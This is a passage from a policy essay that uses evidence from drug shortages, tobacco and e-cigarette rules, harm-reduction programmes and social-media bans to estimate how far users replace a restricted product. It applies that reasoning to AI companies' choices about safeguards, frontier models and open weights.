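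Many users switched to other drugs. Regular injectors used more cocaine in New South Wales, and more amphetamines and sedatives in Victoria. But *Effects of a sustained heroin shortage in three Australian States* (2005) found that this switching did not appear large enough to increase deaths or non-fatal overdoses from those drugs. Measured in deaths, then, rk was close to zero even though r was not. Other harms are harder to measure, because health records capture the effects of stimulants poorly. However, *Supply control and harm reduction* drew on a survey of 165 heroin users in Sydney, along with police and health records, and suggested that extra cocaine use may have offset the health gains.

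The effects of the Australian shortage improved with time. Moore and Schnepel (2021), in *Opioid Use, Health and Crime*, used records of drug offences to identify opioid users and followed them for eight years. At first, drug switching and extra crime, including homicides, offset the gains from fewer overdoses. Most of these harms faded, but the reduction in deaths persisted and saved about one in 48 people in the sample. Under Prohibition, by contrast, the replacement rate appears to have risen over time. A study of only the first year would therefore have made Prohibition look better than it was and the Australian shortage look worse.

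Degenhardt's team analysed 17 series of data from New South Wales and found that the main pattern, which accounted for 47% of the variation, separated the months before January 2001 from those after. Some researchers argued that Australia had merely returned to normal after a glut of heroin in the late 1990s, but a pattern matching the peak of the glut accounted for only 8%. The analysis is good evidence of a sudden break, though it doesn't show the cause. The team thinks law enforcement probably contributed. In 2000 the authorities seized more than 1,000 kilograms of heroin, about 30% of what Australians used in a year, and arrested key people in the few large networks that imported it. The team also warns that Australia was unusual because it is an island with a small heroin market, and its users had good access to treatment and clean needles.

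The United States may recently have had a supply shock on a far larger scale. Deaths from synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl, peaked at 76,000 in 2023 and then fell by more than a third by the end of 2024. Kasey Vangelov, Peter Reuter and colleagues, in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (2026), combined American and Canadian government data with discussions on the website Reddit to argue that fentanyl had become scarcer. The likely cause was tighter Chinese control of the chemicals used to make it, according to Bloomberg's *US Overdose Deaths Drop as Fentanyl Supply Weakens, Study Finds* (2026). By the summer of 2025 opioid deaths had dropped by nearly half, as Caulkins and Reuter write in *What's behind the stunning decline in American opioid deaths?*

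Not everyone accepts this explanation. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* lists rival ones, including harm reduction services and the possibility that many of the people at highest risk had already died. Singer (2026) praises the study in *The Overdose Decline and the Limits of Single-Cause Explanations* but thinks several causes worked together. If a shortage did cause much of the fall, rk was well below 1. That would not be surprising, since fentanyl was among the deadliest drugs on the market and most substitutes were probably less dangerous.

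### OxyContin and the move to heroin

In 2010 the American drug company Purdue Pharma made its prescription painkiller OxyContin harder to misuse while its rivals went on selling their own products, so the case resembles an AI company holding back alone. OxyContin contains a large dose of the opioid oxycodone and releases it over 12 hours, but people who crushed the pill got the whole dose at once. Facing pressure from regulators and the expiry of its patent, Purdue developed a version that was hard to crush or dissolve. It stopped shipping the old pill on 5 August and shipped only the new one from 9 August.

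After a new OxyContin pill replaced the old one in 2010, misuse of the drug fell by about 40% over four years. Heroin deaths more than tripled over the same period, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) compared states to find out whether the new pill was responsible. Before the change, the share of people who misused OxyContin ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island, and was almost uncorrelated with heroin deaths across states. Starting the year after the change, heroin deaths rose most in the states where misuse had been most common, as would be expected if the change drove people to heroin.

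According to Alpert's team, each percentage point by which the new pill reduced OxyContin misuse led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people, or roughly three for every 1,000 people who stopped misusing OxyContin. The team estimates that the new pill may account for up to 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. Deaths from natural and semi-synthetic opioids, the class that includes oxycodone, probably fell, but total overdose deaths did not fall detectably.

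Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, reached the same conclusion with a different method. They searched monthly data for the point when the trend in heroin deaths changed, and found it in September 2010, the month after the switch. None of the seven other opioids the Drug Enforcement Administration tracked showed a similar downturn at that time, which is evidence against a general crackdown as the cause. They concluded that a heroin death replaced every opioid death the new pill prevented. Measured in deaths, rk was therefore about 1, although Alpert's estimates for total deaths are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain or loss.

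A value of 1 for rk could mean that a few people switched to something far deadlier, or that many switched to something slightly deadlier. Alpert's team had no data on heroin use and couldn't tell from deaths alone which had happened. But admissions to treatment for heroin rose by about 51 per 100,000 people in the states' data, compared with fewer than two extra deaths, which suggests that a large number switched. The team also describes a small survey of 153 OxyContin users that supports this. A third had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, most of them with heroin, and only 3% had stopped using drugs altogether.

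Heroin deaths had begun to rise slightly in 2007, so some researchers doubt that the new pill was the main cause of the epidemic. Alpert and colleagues reply that an earlier, gentle rise doesn't explain the sharp break in 2010. Florida closed many clinics that sold opioids freely around this time, but leaving the state out of the analysis hardly changes the result. A West Virginia study, *Comparing the effects of decreasing prescription opioid shipments*, objects that research on OxyContin often ignores changes in the supply of other painkillers. Most of the opioid tablets shipped to West Virginia were generic.

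Opana ER, a rival brand made by Endo, replaced much of the lost OxyContin. Like the original OxyContin, it was a high-dose, slow-release pill that people could crush, and its active ingredient is more prone to abuse than OxyContin's. *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation* (Graham, de New and colleagues, 2023) tracked shipments by brand and found that by January 2012 the increase in Opana ER equalled about 41% of the fall in OxyContin. For this one substitute, r is therefore about 0.41, counting medical use as well as misuse. Opana ER replaced the lost OxyContin almost one for one in Tennessee, West Virginia and Michigan, but only about 3% of it in New Hampshire, Maine and Hawaii.

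When Endo made its own pill, Opana ER, harder to crush in February 2012, another wave of people moved to heroin in the states where the pill had been popular. Graham's team estimates that if people had been unable to switch to Opana ER from 2010, the growth in heroin deaths by 2016 would have been up to 33% smaller, and the growth in synthetic opioid deaths up to 38% smaller. As a substitute still sold in pharmacies, Opana ER kept prescription opioid deaths growing and brought more people into dependence before they, too, moved to heroin.

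The new OxyContin pill might still have prevented some people from starting, a possibility Alpert raised in a research summary by the American Economic Association. Such a benefit would take years to appear, but so far later research gives it little support. Graham and colleagues cite studies that link the new pill to more first-time treatment for heroin, more blood-borne disease and, eventually, large increases in total opioid deaths as fentanyl entered the heroin supply.

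### Whether bans favour stronger drugs

Opponents of drug bans often argue that prohibition itself makes drugs more potent, which they call the iron law of prohibition. If this is true, restriction raises k automatically. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* explains that an illegal seller's largest cost is avoiding detection, and that spirits are easier to hide than beer containing the same amount of alcohol. During Prohibition the price of beer rose by more than 700% and that of spirits by 270%, so spirits cost less than half as much relative to beer as they had before. The institute, which campaigns against drug prohibition, says Americans ended up drinking more spirits than before the ban.

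In the drug shortages, potency fell instead of rising. Methamphetamine became much weaker in 1995, as did street heroin in Australia in 2001 and American fentanyl after 2023. In each case the drug or an ingredient had become scarce, and sellers diluted what they had to make it last. Sellers benefit from concentrated forms when they have plenty of supply and mainly worry about getting caught. The iron law probably describes a long-term tendency in smuggling better than the effect of a sudden shortage.

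People moved from OxyContin to heroin and later to fentanyl, which is often taken to support the law. The spread of fentanyl fits the law better than the move to heroin does, since traffickers can ship the same number of doses in a much smaller package. OxyContin was still legal after 2010, and its users chose heroin because it was cheap, widely available and similar in effect, not because it was easier to smuggle. A restriction can therefore push people towards something worse, but whether it does depends on what else is for sale.

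### Flavoured e-cigarettes

Many American states and cities have banned flavoured e-cigarettes to discourage teenagers from vaping. Most of them still allow shops to sell ordinary cigarettes, which are much more harmful.

Abigail Friedman, a health economist at Yale, studied San Francisco's early ban on all flavoured tobacco. In *A Difference-in-Differences Analysis of Youth Smoking and a Ban on Sales of Flavored Tobacco Products in San Francisco, California* (2021), she used school surveys to compare the city with other districts. After the ban, the odds that an underage high school student had recently smoked more than doubled relative to the trend elsewhere. Critics pointed out that San Francisco's students answered the last survey in late 2018, before the city began enforcing the ban in January 2019. The survey could at most have picked up the effects of shops complying early, so it is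 weak evidence about the effects of an enforced ban.

Later studies covered many more places. *E-cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales* (Friedman, Liber and colleagues, 2023) matched local rules to shop sales. It estimated that shops sold 15 more cigarettes for every small pod of e-cigarette liquid the restrictions stopped them selling. If a pod replaces about a pack of 20, as the e-cigarette maker Juul used to tell customers, r is about 0.75. Shop sales don't include what people buy online or illegally, so total replacement could be higher.

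*Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whaley, 2024) found that in states that restricted flavours, daily vaping among people aged 18 to 29 fell by 3.6 percentage points relative to other states, and daily smoking rose by 2.2 points. If the extra smokers would otherwise have vaped, r is about 0.6. The restrictions then increase total harm if daily smoking is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as daily vaping, and most health authorities think the ratio is much higher. The estimate is reliable only if vaping and smoking in the restricting states would otherwise have changed about as much as they did in the other states.

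Massachusetts banned menthol cigarettes along with flavoured e-cigarettes, and its results look better. Asare and colleagues (2022) found that cigarette sales there fell relative to other states. Some smokers crossed into neighbouring states to buy menthols, so smoking fell less than sales did. Even so, the contrast fits the Opana ER case, where a restriction did worse because an equally risky substitute stayed on sale.

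### Crime prevention and the British gas supply

Preventing a crime in one place can move it to another, and police and criminologists long worried that it would do nothing more. If a car park installs cameras, for example, thieves can walk to the next one. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. The evaluations contained 574 observations of what happened to crime nearby or to other kinds of crime. Crime appeared to move in 26% of them. In 27%, crime also fell in places or categories that the measure hadn't targeted, which amounts to a negative r.

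Counting observations doesn't measure how much crime moved. Thirteen of the studies allowed a comparison of the amounts displaced and prevented, and in those, less crime tended to be displaced than prevented, so r was usually below 1. However, evaluators mostly look at neighbouring streets and similar offences, so they could miss a burglar who travels across the city or takes up fraud. The review is therefore good evidence that displacement isn't complete, but weaker evidence of exactly how much crime is displaced.

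The effect was even clearer in Britain, where the gas industry replaced the toxic gas piped into homes with a non-toxic kind during the 1960s and early 1970s, for reasons unrelated to suicide. *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicide was rising in most other European countries. Domestic gas accounted for more than 40% of these deaths in 1963 and almost none by 1975.

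If everyone affected had died in some other way, the total would not have fallen. If nothing else changed, the figures imply an r between 0.1 and 0.2. Other things did change, including medical care, but they are unlikely to explain most of the fall, given the comparison with the rest of Europe. The gas industry unintentionally prevented many deaths without treating anyone's distress.

### Why people replace some things and not others

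A suicidal crisis often passes, and most people who survive one do not later die by suicide. Many crimes also depend on an opportunity that the offender happens to notice. When the intention is short-lived, even a small obstacle can delay someone until it passes. People dependent on opioids, however, need them every day and go into withdrawal without them. This difference is a large part of why r was so low for British gas and so high for OxyContin.

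Established demand doesn't guarantee that a lost supply will be fully replaced, though. Australian heroin users were as dependent as American OxyContin users, but after 2001 heroin became far more expensive for them, and the drugs that were easier to find had different effects and were less likely to kill them. Americans who gave up OxyContin could cheaply buy heroin, a close substitute. Evans and colleagues found that heroin deaths rose most in states where both heroin and prescription opioids had already been widely available. A dealer already in business can serve a new customer the same day, but where there is no dealer, someone has to set up a supply, and some users will quit or enter treatment in the meantime.

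When restrictions leave a substitute on sale, much of the difference in their effects comes from how much effort it takes to get the substitute. A young adult who can no longer buy flavoured e-cigarettes can buy cigarettes at the same counter, but a smoker in Massachusetts who wants menthols has to drive to another state. A thief who finds one car park guarded has to look for another target and may not think it worth the trouble. Trying another AI chatbot after a refusal takes less effort than any of these, so r is probably high for ordinary requests, though some people who act on impulse will not bother.

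### From many users to a few makers

Nearly all these studies measure how many users moved to something that already existed. When a company is deciding whether to build an AI model more capable than any yet built, its users have no equal substitute to move to. The effect of its decision depends on whether another maker would build one, and how soon. Studies of drinkers and smokers can't show this, because alcohol and cigarettes have many possible suppliers.

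The shortages of methamphetamine and Australian heroin are closer parallels to frontier AI, because each began when the authorities disrupted a few large suppliers. Methamphetamine prices returned to their earlier level within four months, while heroin deaths in Australia stayed low for years. Having few suppliers made the initial cut possible in both cases, but how fast others filled the gap depended on whether methamphetamine producers could find other ingredients and whether traffickers still thought Australia was worth supplying. For frontier AI, the speed of replacement would depend on who has enough advanced chips and money, and whether the remaining companies would spend more on training after a competitor stopped.

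Drug deaths are also common enough, at tens of thousands a year, that researchers can detect a change within months and compare one state with another. They can't do this for a catastrophe that has never happened and would affect every state at once. They also can't tell from the drug studies how much a delay would reduce such a risk, because nobody used the 18 months of scarce methamphetamine to make the drug safer.

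Drugs also run out. When Australian police seized a tonne of heroin, traffickers had to pay for every gram they sent to replace it. A published open-weight model never becomes scarce in this way, because anyone who has it can copy it almost for free.

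## What happened when people were offered a safer version

Bans show what people do when a supplier leaves. If the displacement argument is right, people should also switch from a careless supplier to a careful one when they can. Public health services have tested this prediction through harm reduction, which means making a risky activity safer for the people who do it instead of trying to stop them.

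People can use a safer version in place of the dangerous one or in addition to it, and some may take it up who would otherwise have used neither. Suppose a use of the dangerous version does k times as much harm as a use of the safer one, and a share p of the safer version's use replaces dangerous use. Offering the safer version then reduces total harm when

p × k > 1.

If each use of the dangerous version does ten times as much harm as a use of the safer one, the safer version reduces total harm when more than one in ten of its uses replaces a use of the dangerous one.

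This is the break-even condition with p in place of r, but the two shares can differ when a product creates a habit. Some people who moved from OxyContin to heroin might never have tried heroin if they hadn't first become dependent on a legal pill. So if people turn to something worse after a product disappears, that doesn't prove the product had been keeping them away from it.

### Adults who smoke

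*A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (Hajek, Phillips-Waller and Przulj, 2019) followed 886 smokers who wanted help from British stop-smoking services. Each person received, at random, either nicotine-replacement products, such as patches and gum, or a starter pack with a refillable e-cigarette. Everyone also got weekly support for at least four weeks. After a year, breath tests confirmed that 18.0% of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of the nicotine-replacement group.

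Among the people who stopped smoking, 80% of the e-cigarette group were still vaping a year later, while only 9% of the other group still used nicotine replacement. So most of those who quit with e-cigarettes had swapped one source of nicotine for another. But of the 173 people in the e-cigarette group who were vaping at the end of the year, only 63 counted as having stopped smoking. Some of the other 110 may have quit late or missed the breath test, but many were probably vaping in addition to smoking rather than instead of it.

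Cochrane's *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, a review of the medical evidence updated in August 2026, covers 80 studies and nearly 30,000 adult smokers. It estimates that, of every 100 people who try to quit, 8 to 10 succeed for at least six months using nicotine e-cigarettes, compared with 6 using nicotine replacement and 5 with no help or only counselling. The reviewers are confident that e-cigarettes work better than nicotine replacement, though about nine in ten attempts with them still fail.

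The advantage may also depend on the setting. *Role of e-cigarettes and pharmacotherapy during attempts to quit cigarette smoking* followed American daily smokers who tried to quit between 2013 and 2016, outside any trial. About 10% stayed off cigarettes for a year or more, whether they had used e-cigarettes, medicines or nothing. Those smokers had chosen their own method, and many used earlier devices that delivered less nicotine. The result therefore doesn't refute the trials, but it suggests that putting a safer product on sale achieves less than giving it to people who have asked for help.

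E-cigarettes seem to work partly because they resemble smoking. In a Canadian trial, *The Effect of 12-Week e-Cigarette Use on Smoking Abstinence at 1 Year*, 19.7% of people given nicotine-free e-cigarettes had not smoked in the week before the one-year check, compared with 9.9% of those who had only counselling. With nicotine, the figure was 23.6%. Under 4% of each group had stayed off cigarettes for the whole year. People who keep vaping after they quit smoking may also be less likely to relapse. In a new analysis of the British trial, *Continuing use of e‐cigarettes after stopping smoking and relapse*, Hajek, Przulj and colleagues (2026) found that among people who were not smoking at six months, 38% of the e-cigarette group had relapsed by the end of the year, compared with 52% of the nicotine-replacement group. This comparison is weaker than the original one because it covers only people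 who had already quit, and the two treatments may have helped different kinds of smokers quit.

### Teenagers who had never smoked

Everyone in those trials already smoked, so the trials could not detect new users. In the United States there were a great many. The National Youth Tobacco Survey, run by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that the share of high school students who had vaped in the past month rose from 1.5% in 2011 to 27.5% in 2019. Past-month smoking fell from 15.8% to 5.8%. Even if smoking had stayed at its 2011 level and vaping had attracted every one of those smokers, nearly 12 in every 100 students would have been vaping without being smokers. (The survey moved from paper to screens in 2019, so the comparison is not exact.)

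How much this matters depends partly on whether teenagers who vape go on to smoke. Soneji, Barrington-Trimis and colleagues (2017) pooled nine studies of young people who had never smoked and found that about 30% of those who had tried vaping later tried cigarettes, against 8% of those who hadn't. But teenagers who try one risky thing are more likely to try another, and statistical adjustments can't fully account for this. Smoking also kept falling while vaping spread, and by 2024 only 1.7% of high school students smoked. If vaping led many teenagers to smoke, something else must have reduced smoking by even more.

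If smoking were ten times as harmful as vaping, one smoker who switched completely would offset the harm to nine new vapers who would never have smoked. Vaping could then reduce total harm even with many new users, though it would harm teenagers while helping smokers. The British clinics limited the harm to teenagers by giving e-cigarettes only to smokers. Juul, which sold to the general public, agreed in 2022 to pay nearly $440 million to settle an investigation by more than 30 states into whether it had marketed its e-cigarettes to teenagers.

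### Heroin prescribed in clinics

Several countries have tried giving pharmaceutical heroin to people who kept using street heroin despite treatment. The patients inject it at a clinic while staff watch. In an English trial of 127 people, Strang, Metrebian and colleagues (2010) tested patients' urine every week to measure directly whether the treatment was replacing street heroin. In the fourth to sixth months, 72% of patients who received heroin tested negative for street heroin at least half the time, compared with 27% of those who received methadone by mouth, the standard substitute.

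Prescribed heroin also kept people in treatment. In a Canadian trial, Oviedo-Joekes, Brissette and colleagues (2009) found that 88% of the heroin group were still in treatment or had stopped using drugs after a year, compared with 54% of the methadone group. Ten patients overdosed on the prescribed heroin, so it was still dangerous, but its strength was known and a nurse was present when patients took it.

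These clinics had little chance to create new users, since they admitted only people with a long history of dependence. Switzerland opened heroin clinics in 1994, and Nordt and Stohler (2006) estimated that the number of people in Zurich who began using heroin regularly fell from 850 in 1990 to 150 in 2002. The decline started before the clinics opened and most Swiss patients received methadone, so the clinics can't explain much of it. But the figures are some evidence against the fear that prescribing heroin would attract a new generation of users.

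### Opioids to take home in British Columbia

In March 2020 the Canadian province of British Columbia began a policy it called safer supply. Doctors and nurse practitioners could prescribe opioids to people at risk of overdose, including up to 14 tablets a day of hydromorphone, a strong painkiller. The prescriber decided whether patients had to take the drugs under supervision.

*British Columbia's Safer Opioid Supply Policy and Opioid Outcomes* (Nguyen, Mital and colleagues, 2024) compared the province with Manitoba and Saskatchewan over the next two years and found that hospital admissions for opioid poisoning rose by 63% relative to those provinces. The same team's *Safer Opioid Supply, Subsequent Drug Decriminalization, and Opioid Overdoses* (2025) used data to the end of 2023 and a weighted mix of six provinces that matched British Columbia more closely. It put the rise under safer supply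 alone at 33%, or about 93 extra admissions every three months. Neither analysis found a clear change in deaths, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large rise or fall.

Slaunwhite and colleagues, whose work the team discusses, had found by contrast that people who received the prescriptions were less likely to overdose or die than similar people who did not. Both findings could be true if the tablets helped patients but harmed others. Some patients traded their tablets for street drugs, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the tablets may have attracted new users, including young people. About 3% of the province's opioid users were in the programme, but each could receive many tablets.

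The evidence for this explanation is incomplete. Provincial totals don't show who went to hospital or what they had taken, so it is still a guess that there were new users. The policy also began in the same month as the pandemic, but the researchers adjusted for pandemic restrictions, and the estimated rise was larger when they left out the first year, which makes the pandemic a less likely cause. Street drugs may also have become more dangerous in British Columbia than elsewhere, and the researchers had no data on them.

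Together, the studies suggest that safer supply replaced some street opioids and added to others. Two differences from the heroin trials probably matter. Patients in safer supply programmes told researchers that hydromorphone was a poor substitute for the drugs they were used to, by then often fentanyl. In the heroin trials, patients also injected in front of a nurse, so they couldn't sell the dose afterwards.

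### Making the same drugs less deadly

At a supervised injection site, people inject street drugs they have brought with them, and staff step in if they overdose. The place is safer, but the drugs are the same. Vancouver opened the first such site in North America in September 2003. *Reduction in overdose mortality* (Marshall, Milloy and colleagues, 2011) used coroners' records to compare roughly two years before the opening with two years after. The rate of fatal overdoses fell by 35% within 500 metres of the site, compared with 9% in the rest of the city.

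That result is promising, but it is based on a small number of deaths, 56 before the site opened and 33 after. The fall was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers assumed that the local population had not grown. It is also surprisingly large for a site with 12 seats in a neighbourhood of about 5,000 injectors. *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality* (Gariépy, Prowse and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 5% of the neighbourhood's injections took place there. If those injections had carried an average risk, moving them indoors would have prevented about 5% of deaths. To account for the whole fall, the site must have attracted people at unusually high risk or changed how they injected elsewhere, though chance may also have contributed.

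Later evidence on supervised consumption sites is mixed. Gariépy and colleagues reviewed six Canadian studies from the fentanyl era. The two with the best comparison groups found no significant effect on deaths across whole provinces, though deaths fell near some sites, such as Edmonton's. Canadian sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024 without a reported death on the premises, so they protect the people inside, but they reach too few people to change total deaths much. In Ontario, less than 1% of risky drug use happens at these sites.

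Little evidence suggests that the Vancouver site increased drug use. Marshall and colleagues report that 24% of the neighbourhood's injectors used heroin daily in 2001 and 25% did in 2005, while daily cocaine injection fell slightly. These figures cover only existing injectors, but the site has little to offer beginners, since people must bring their own drugs and inject in front of a nurse.

Naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses, may lead people to take more risks by making overdoses less deadly, much as states in one of the race models deploy a dangerous technology sooner once it becomes a little safer. American states passed laws widening access to naloxone at different times, and Doleac and Mukherjee (2022), in *The Effects of Naloxone Access Laws on Opioid Abuse, Mortality, and Crime*, used the differences in timing as a natural experiment. They found more opioid-related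 emergency visits and thefts after the laws, and no measurable net fall in deaths. An earlier version, *The Moral Hazard of Lifesaving Innovations* (2018), reported a 14% rise in opioid deaths in the Midwest and described the results as consistent with riskier drug use.

Critics replied that the laws were a poor measure of access. Leana Wen, then Baltimore's health commissioner, pointed out in CNBC's *A controversial study suggests anti-overdose med naloxone increases reckless opioid use* (2018) that passing a law doesn't immediately get naloxone to everyone. Emergency visits are also an ambiguous sign of risk-taking, because someone who would have died at home without naloxone may survive and go to hospital.

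Other researchers studied similar laws and got different results. Rees, Sabia and colleagues (2019), in *With a Little Help from My Friends*, linked the laws to 9 to 11% fewer opioid deaths between 1999 and 2014, with no increase in recreational use of painkillers. Alexeev (2026), in *A closer look at Doleac and Mukherjee (2022)*, found that the original study had wrong dates for the laws, search data whose origin could not be verified, and invalid statistical tests. When Alexeev corrected these problems, the rise in emergency admissions disappeared.

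Studies of individuals also give little support to the worry that people take more risks when they have naloxone. Colledge-Frisby, Rathnayake and colleagues (2023), in *Injection Drug Use Frequency Before and After Take-Home Naloxone Training*, followed 189 people in Melbourne and found no significant change in how often they injected after they received naloxone and learned to use it. The sample was small, so a rise of up to 20% remains possible, but five earlier studies of heroin use found no increase either. Naloxone can also bring on withdrawal, so people who use opioids have a reason to avoid needing it. There is now little good evidence that wider access made people reckless, though it is less certain how many lives the access laws saved.

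### When people switched

People gave up the dangerous version most often when the safer one met the same demand. Heroin users were more likely to stay on prescribed heroin than on methadone, and smokers were more likely to quit with e-cigarettes than with nicotine patches. But the features that persuade existing users to switch can also attract people who have never used either version, as when teenagers took up e-cigarettes but not patches.

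The clinics avoided most of this problem by accepting only people who already smoked or injected, and by not advertising to anyone else. The heroin clinics also kept control of the drug until the patient had used it. By contrast, American e-cigarette companies sold an attractive product to the public, and British Columbia let patients take tablets home. In both places the safer version could reach people who had never used the dangerous one, although only the American surveys show that this happened on a large scale.

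### How an AI company differs from a clinic

Unlike a clinic, which knows what its patients were using before they arrived, a commercial AI company usually doesn't know what its users were using. It earns money from a new user whether that person has left a careless rival or has never used such a product, so it has a reason to advertise to everyone. A company that offers risky content with safeguards, arguing that people would otherwise get it somewhere worse, is more like Juul than a stop-smoking service unless it limits whom it serves.

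The difference in safety may also be much smaller for chatbots. Prescribed heroin and e-cigarettes could attract some new users and still reduce total harm because street heroin and cigarettes are so dangerous. If a rival's chatbot is only 1.5 times as harmful as the careful company's, at least two-thirds of the careful product's use must replace use of the rival's to avoid increasing total harm.

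The users who switch may also not be the ones most likely to cause harm. Someone who wants help with ordinary work will be willing to use a careful company's chatbot, but someone who wants what that company refuses to provide has a reason to stay with its rival, just as a fentanyl user offered hydromorphone has a reason to stay with fentanyl. The careful company could then win most of the market while the rival kept most of the harmful use.

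An AI company that runs its model on its own computers has one of the heroin clinics' advantages, because it can watch for misuse and cut people off. It gives this up when it publishes the weights, much as British Columbia's prescribers did when they let patients take tablets home.

A company could launch a risky feature in some countries several months before others to find out whether people use its product instead of less careful ones or in addition to them. If use of its product grew in the early countries while use of the less careful products stayed the same, the company would have increased total use.

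## Where users went after app store removals, platform bans and age checks

Online services resemble AI chatbots more closely than heroin or cigarettes do. Most are free, and people can usually switch to a rival within minutes, so one would expect the replacement rate r to be high. Researchers can also measure use more directly than they can for illegal drugs, because software can record what people do on their phones.

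### Blocking an app on one person's phone

In spring 2021, the economist Guy Aridor installed parental control software on the Android phones of 374 people, mostly students, which recorded how long they spent on each app. He then blocked Instagram for a randomly chosen third of them and YouTube for another third, for one or two weeks (*Market Definition in the Attention Economy*, 2022).

People who lost Instagram spent 22.7% more time on other social apps and about 10% more on messaging apps, but Aridor estimates that 82% of the lost Instagram time moved off the phone, as did 93% of the lost YouTube time. If only phone apps count as substitutes, r is about 0.18 for Instagram and 0.07 for YouTube. The Instagram estimate is very uncertain, since the share that moved off the phone could be anywhere from 26% to 94%.

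Some of that time went to other screens. Aridor blocked the apps only on phones, and people in the YouTube group watched about nine more minutes of YouTube a day on their computers. Before the block, they had watched an average of 49 minutes a day on their phones. His survey of what else they did was inconclusive, but the published version, *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy* (2025), concludes that people moved substantially to non-digital activities.

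A larger experiment found more switching between apps. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, paid randomly chosen users to spend less time on Facebook or Instagram. About 39% of the lost Facebook time and 29% of the lost Instagram time went offline, so r was about 0.6 for Facebook and 0.7 for Instagram if every kind of app counts. The researchers were working for Meta in an antitrust case, in which the company argued that its two services compete with a wide range of other activities. Their Instagram result still falls within Aridor's range.

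The answer also depends on what counts as a substitute. Only 6% of the lost Facebook time went to Instagram and Snapchat, while games took more of it than any other kind of app. r is about 0.6 if the harm of Facebook is the time people spend on their phones, but it may be much closer to 0.06 if the harm comes from comparing oneself with friends and acquaintances.

### India's TikTok ban

In both experiments, people lost an app that their friends kept using. Aridor expects a complete shutdown to shift more time to rival apps, because friends and creators would move there too. Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues tested this idea in *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025), while the United States was considering a ban on TikTok. They found that people valued other social apps substantially more if everyone lost TikTok than if they alone gave it up.

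On 29 June 2020, India banned TikTok, which had about 200 million users there, along with 58 other Chinese apps. The economist John List, one of Goodman's co-authors, analysed the effects for Meta's side of the antitrust case. According to The Verge's *Facebook and Instagram benefited from India's TikTok ban*, he found that time spent on Facebook and Instagram rose by 20% within about two weeks. Many people evidently switched fast, but we can't calculate r from this figure without knowing how many hours Indians had been spending on TikTok.

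Smaller apps grew too. One rival said it had added 22 million users in 48 hours (Reuters, *Indian video-sharing apps surge in popularity on TikTok ban*, 2020). Chan estimated how much first-time installs of three alternatives grew in the first three weeks after the ban (*Installs of India's Top TikTok Alternatives Grew 155% Following Its Ban There*, 2020).

Time's *What Happened When India Banned TikTok* reports that most of the Indian alternatives later folded. Within months of the ban, Instagram had launched Reels and YouTube had launched Shorts, both short-video feeds like TikTok's. The start-ups couldn't compete with companies already so well established in India, according to The Financial Gazette's *The ghosts of India's TikTok*. A study of the first month would therefore have missed the substitutes that lasted, because the largest rivals had not yet built them.

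Whether this switching defeated the ban depends on the ban's purpose. If the danger was that a Chinese company held Indians' data, an hour on Instagram does none of that harm, so the relative harm, k, is zero and it doesn't matter how many people switched. If the danger was that teenagers spent too long watching short videos, k is close to 1 and the new apps undid much of the benefit. The ban also hurt small creators, who found it harder to attract an audience on the American apps, as WRAL's *What Happened When India Pulled the Plug on TikTok* reports.

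### Parler's users

Parler was a social network popular with American conspiracy theorists and the far right. It had around 2.3 million daily users in January 2021, when a mob attacked the US Capitol. Google and Apple removed its app from their stores, and on 11 January Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler stayed offline until another host took it on in late February.

*Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2023) used data from people paid by the research company Nielsen to let it track their computers or phones. It compared 344 active Parler users with 652 similar people who had used other fringe sites, such as Gab, Rumble and Telegram, but had barely used Parler. Relative to the comparison group, Parler users' chance of visiting Parler on a given day fell by 7.4 percentage points on computers and 17.6 points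 on phones after the deplatforming, while their chance of visiting another fringe site rose by 10.9 and 15.9 points.

Dividing the gains by the losses gives an r of about 1.5 on computers and 0.9 on phones. Both figures are rough, and neither is clearly different from 1, because the net change in fringe use was small and not statistically significant. The true figure could be higher, because the comparison group was already using the sites that Parler's users moved to. If the newcomers made those sites livelier, the comparison group may have visited more often too, which would hide some of the increase. The study counted visits, so it doesn't show how long people stayed or what they read.

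Parler later tightened its own rules. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) found that posts became less toxic afterwards and linked to fewer conspiracy and pseudoscience articles, although users shared more links to questionable sources overall. If the shutdown prompted the new rules, it may have done some good, even though it didn't reduce the use of fringe platforms while Parler was offline.

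### Reddit's banned communities

Reddit's bans had better results than Parler's removal. In 2015 Reddit, a mainstream site with thousands of discussion forums, closed r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked fat people, and r/CoonTown, a white supremacist forum. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, in *You Can't Stay Here*, analysed more than 100 million posts and comments to see whether members of the two forums continued their hate speech elsewhere on the site. More members than expected stopped using Reddit, and those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80%.

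Those results don't show what happened to the people who left. According to the BBC's *Reddit troll ban helped cut hateful speech*, the study suggests the ban had no significant impact beyond Reddit.

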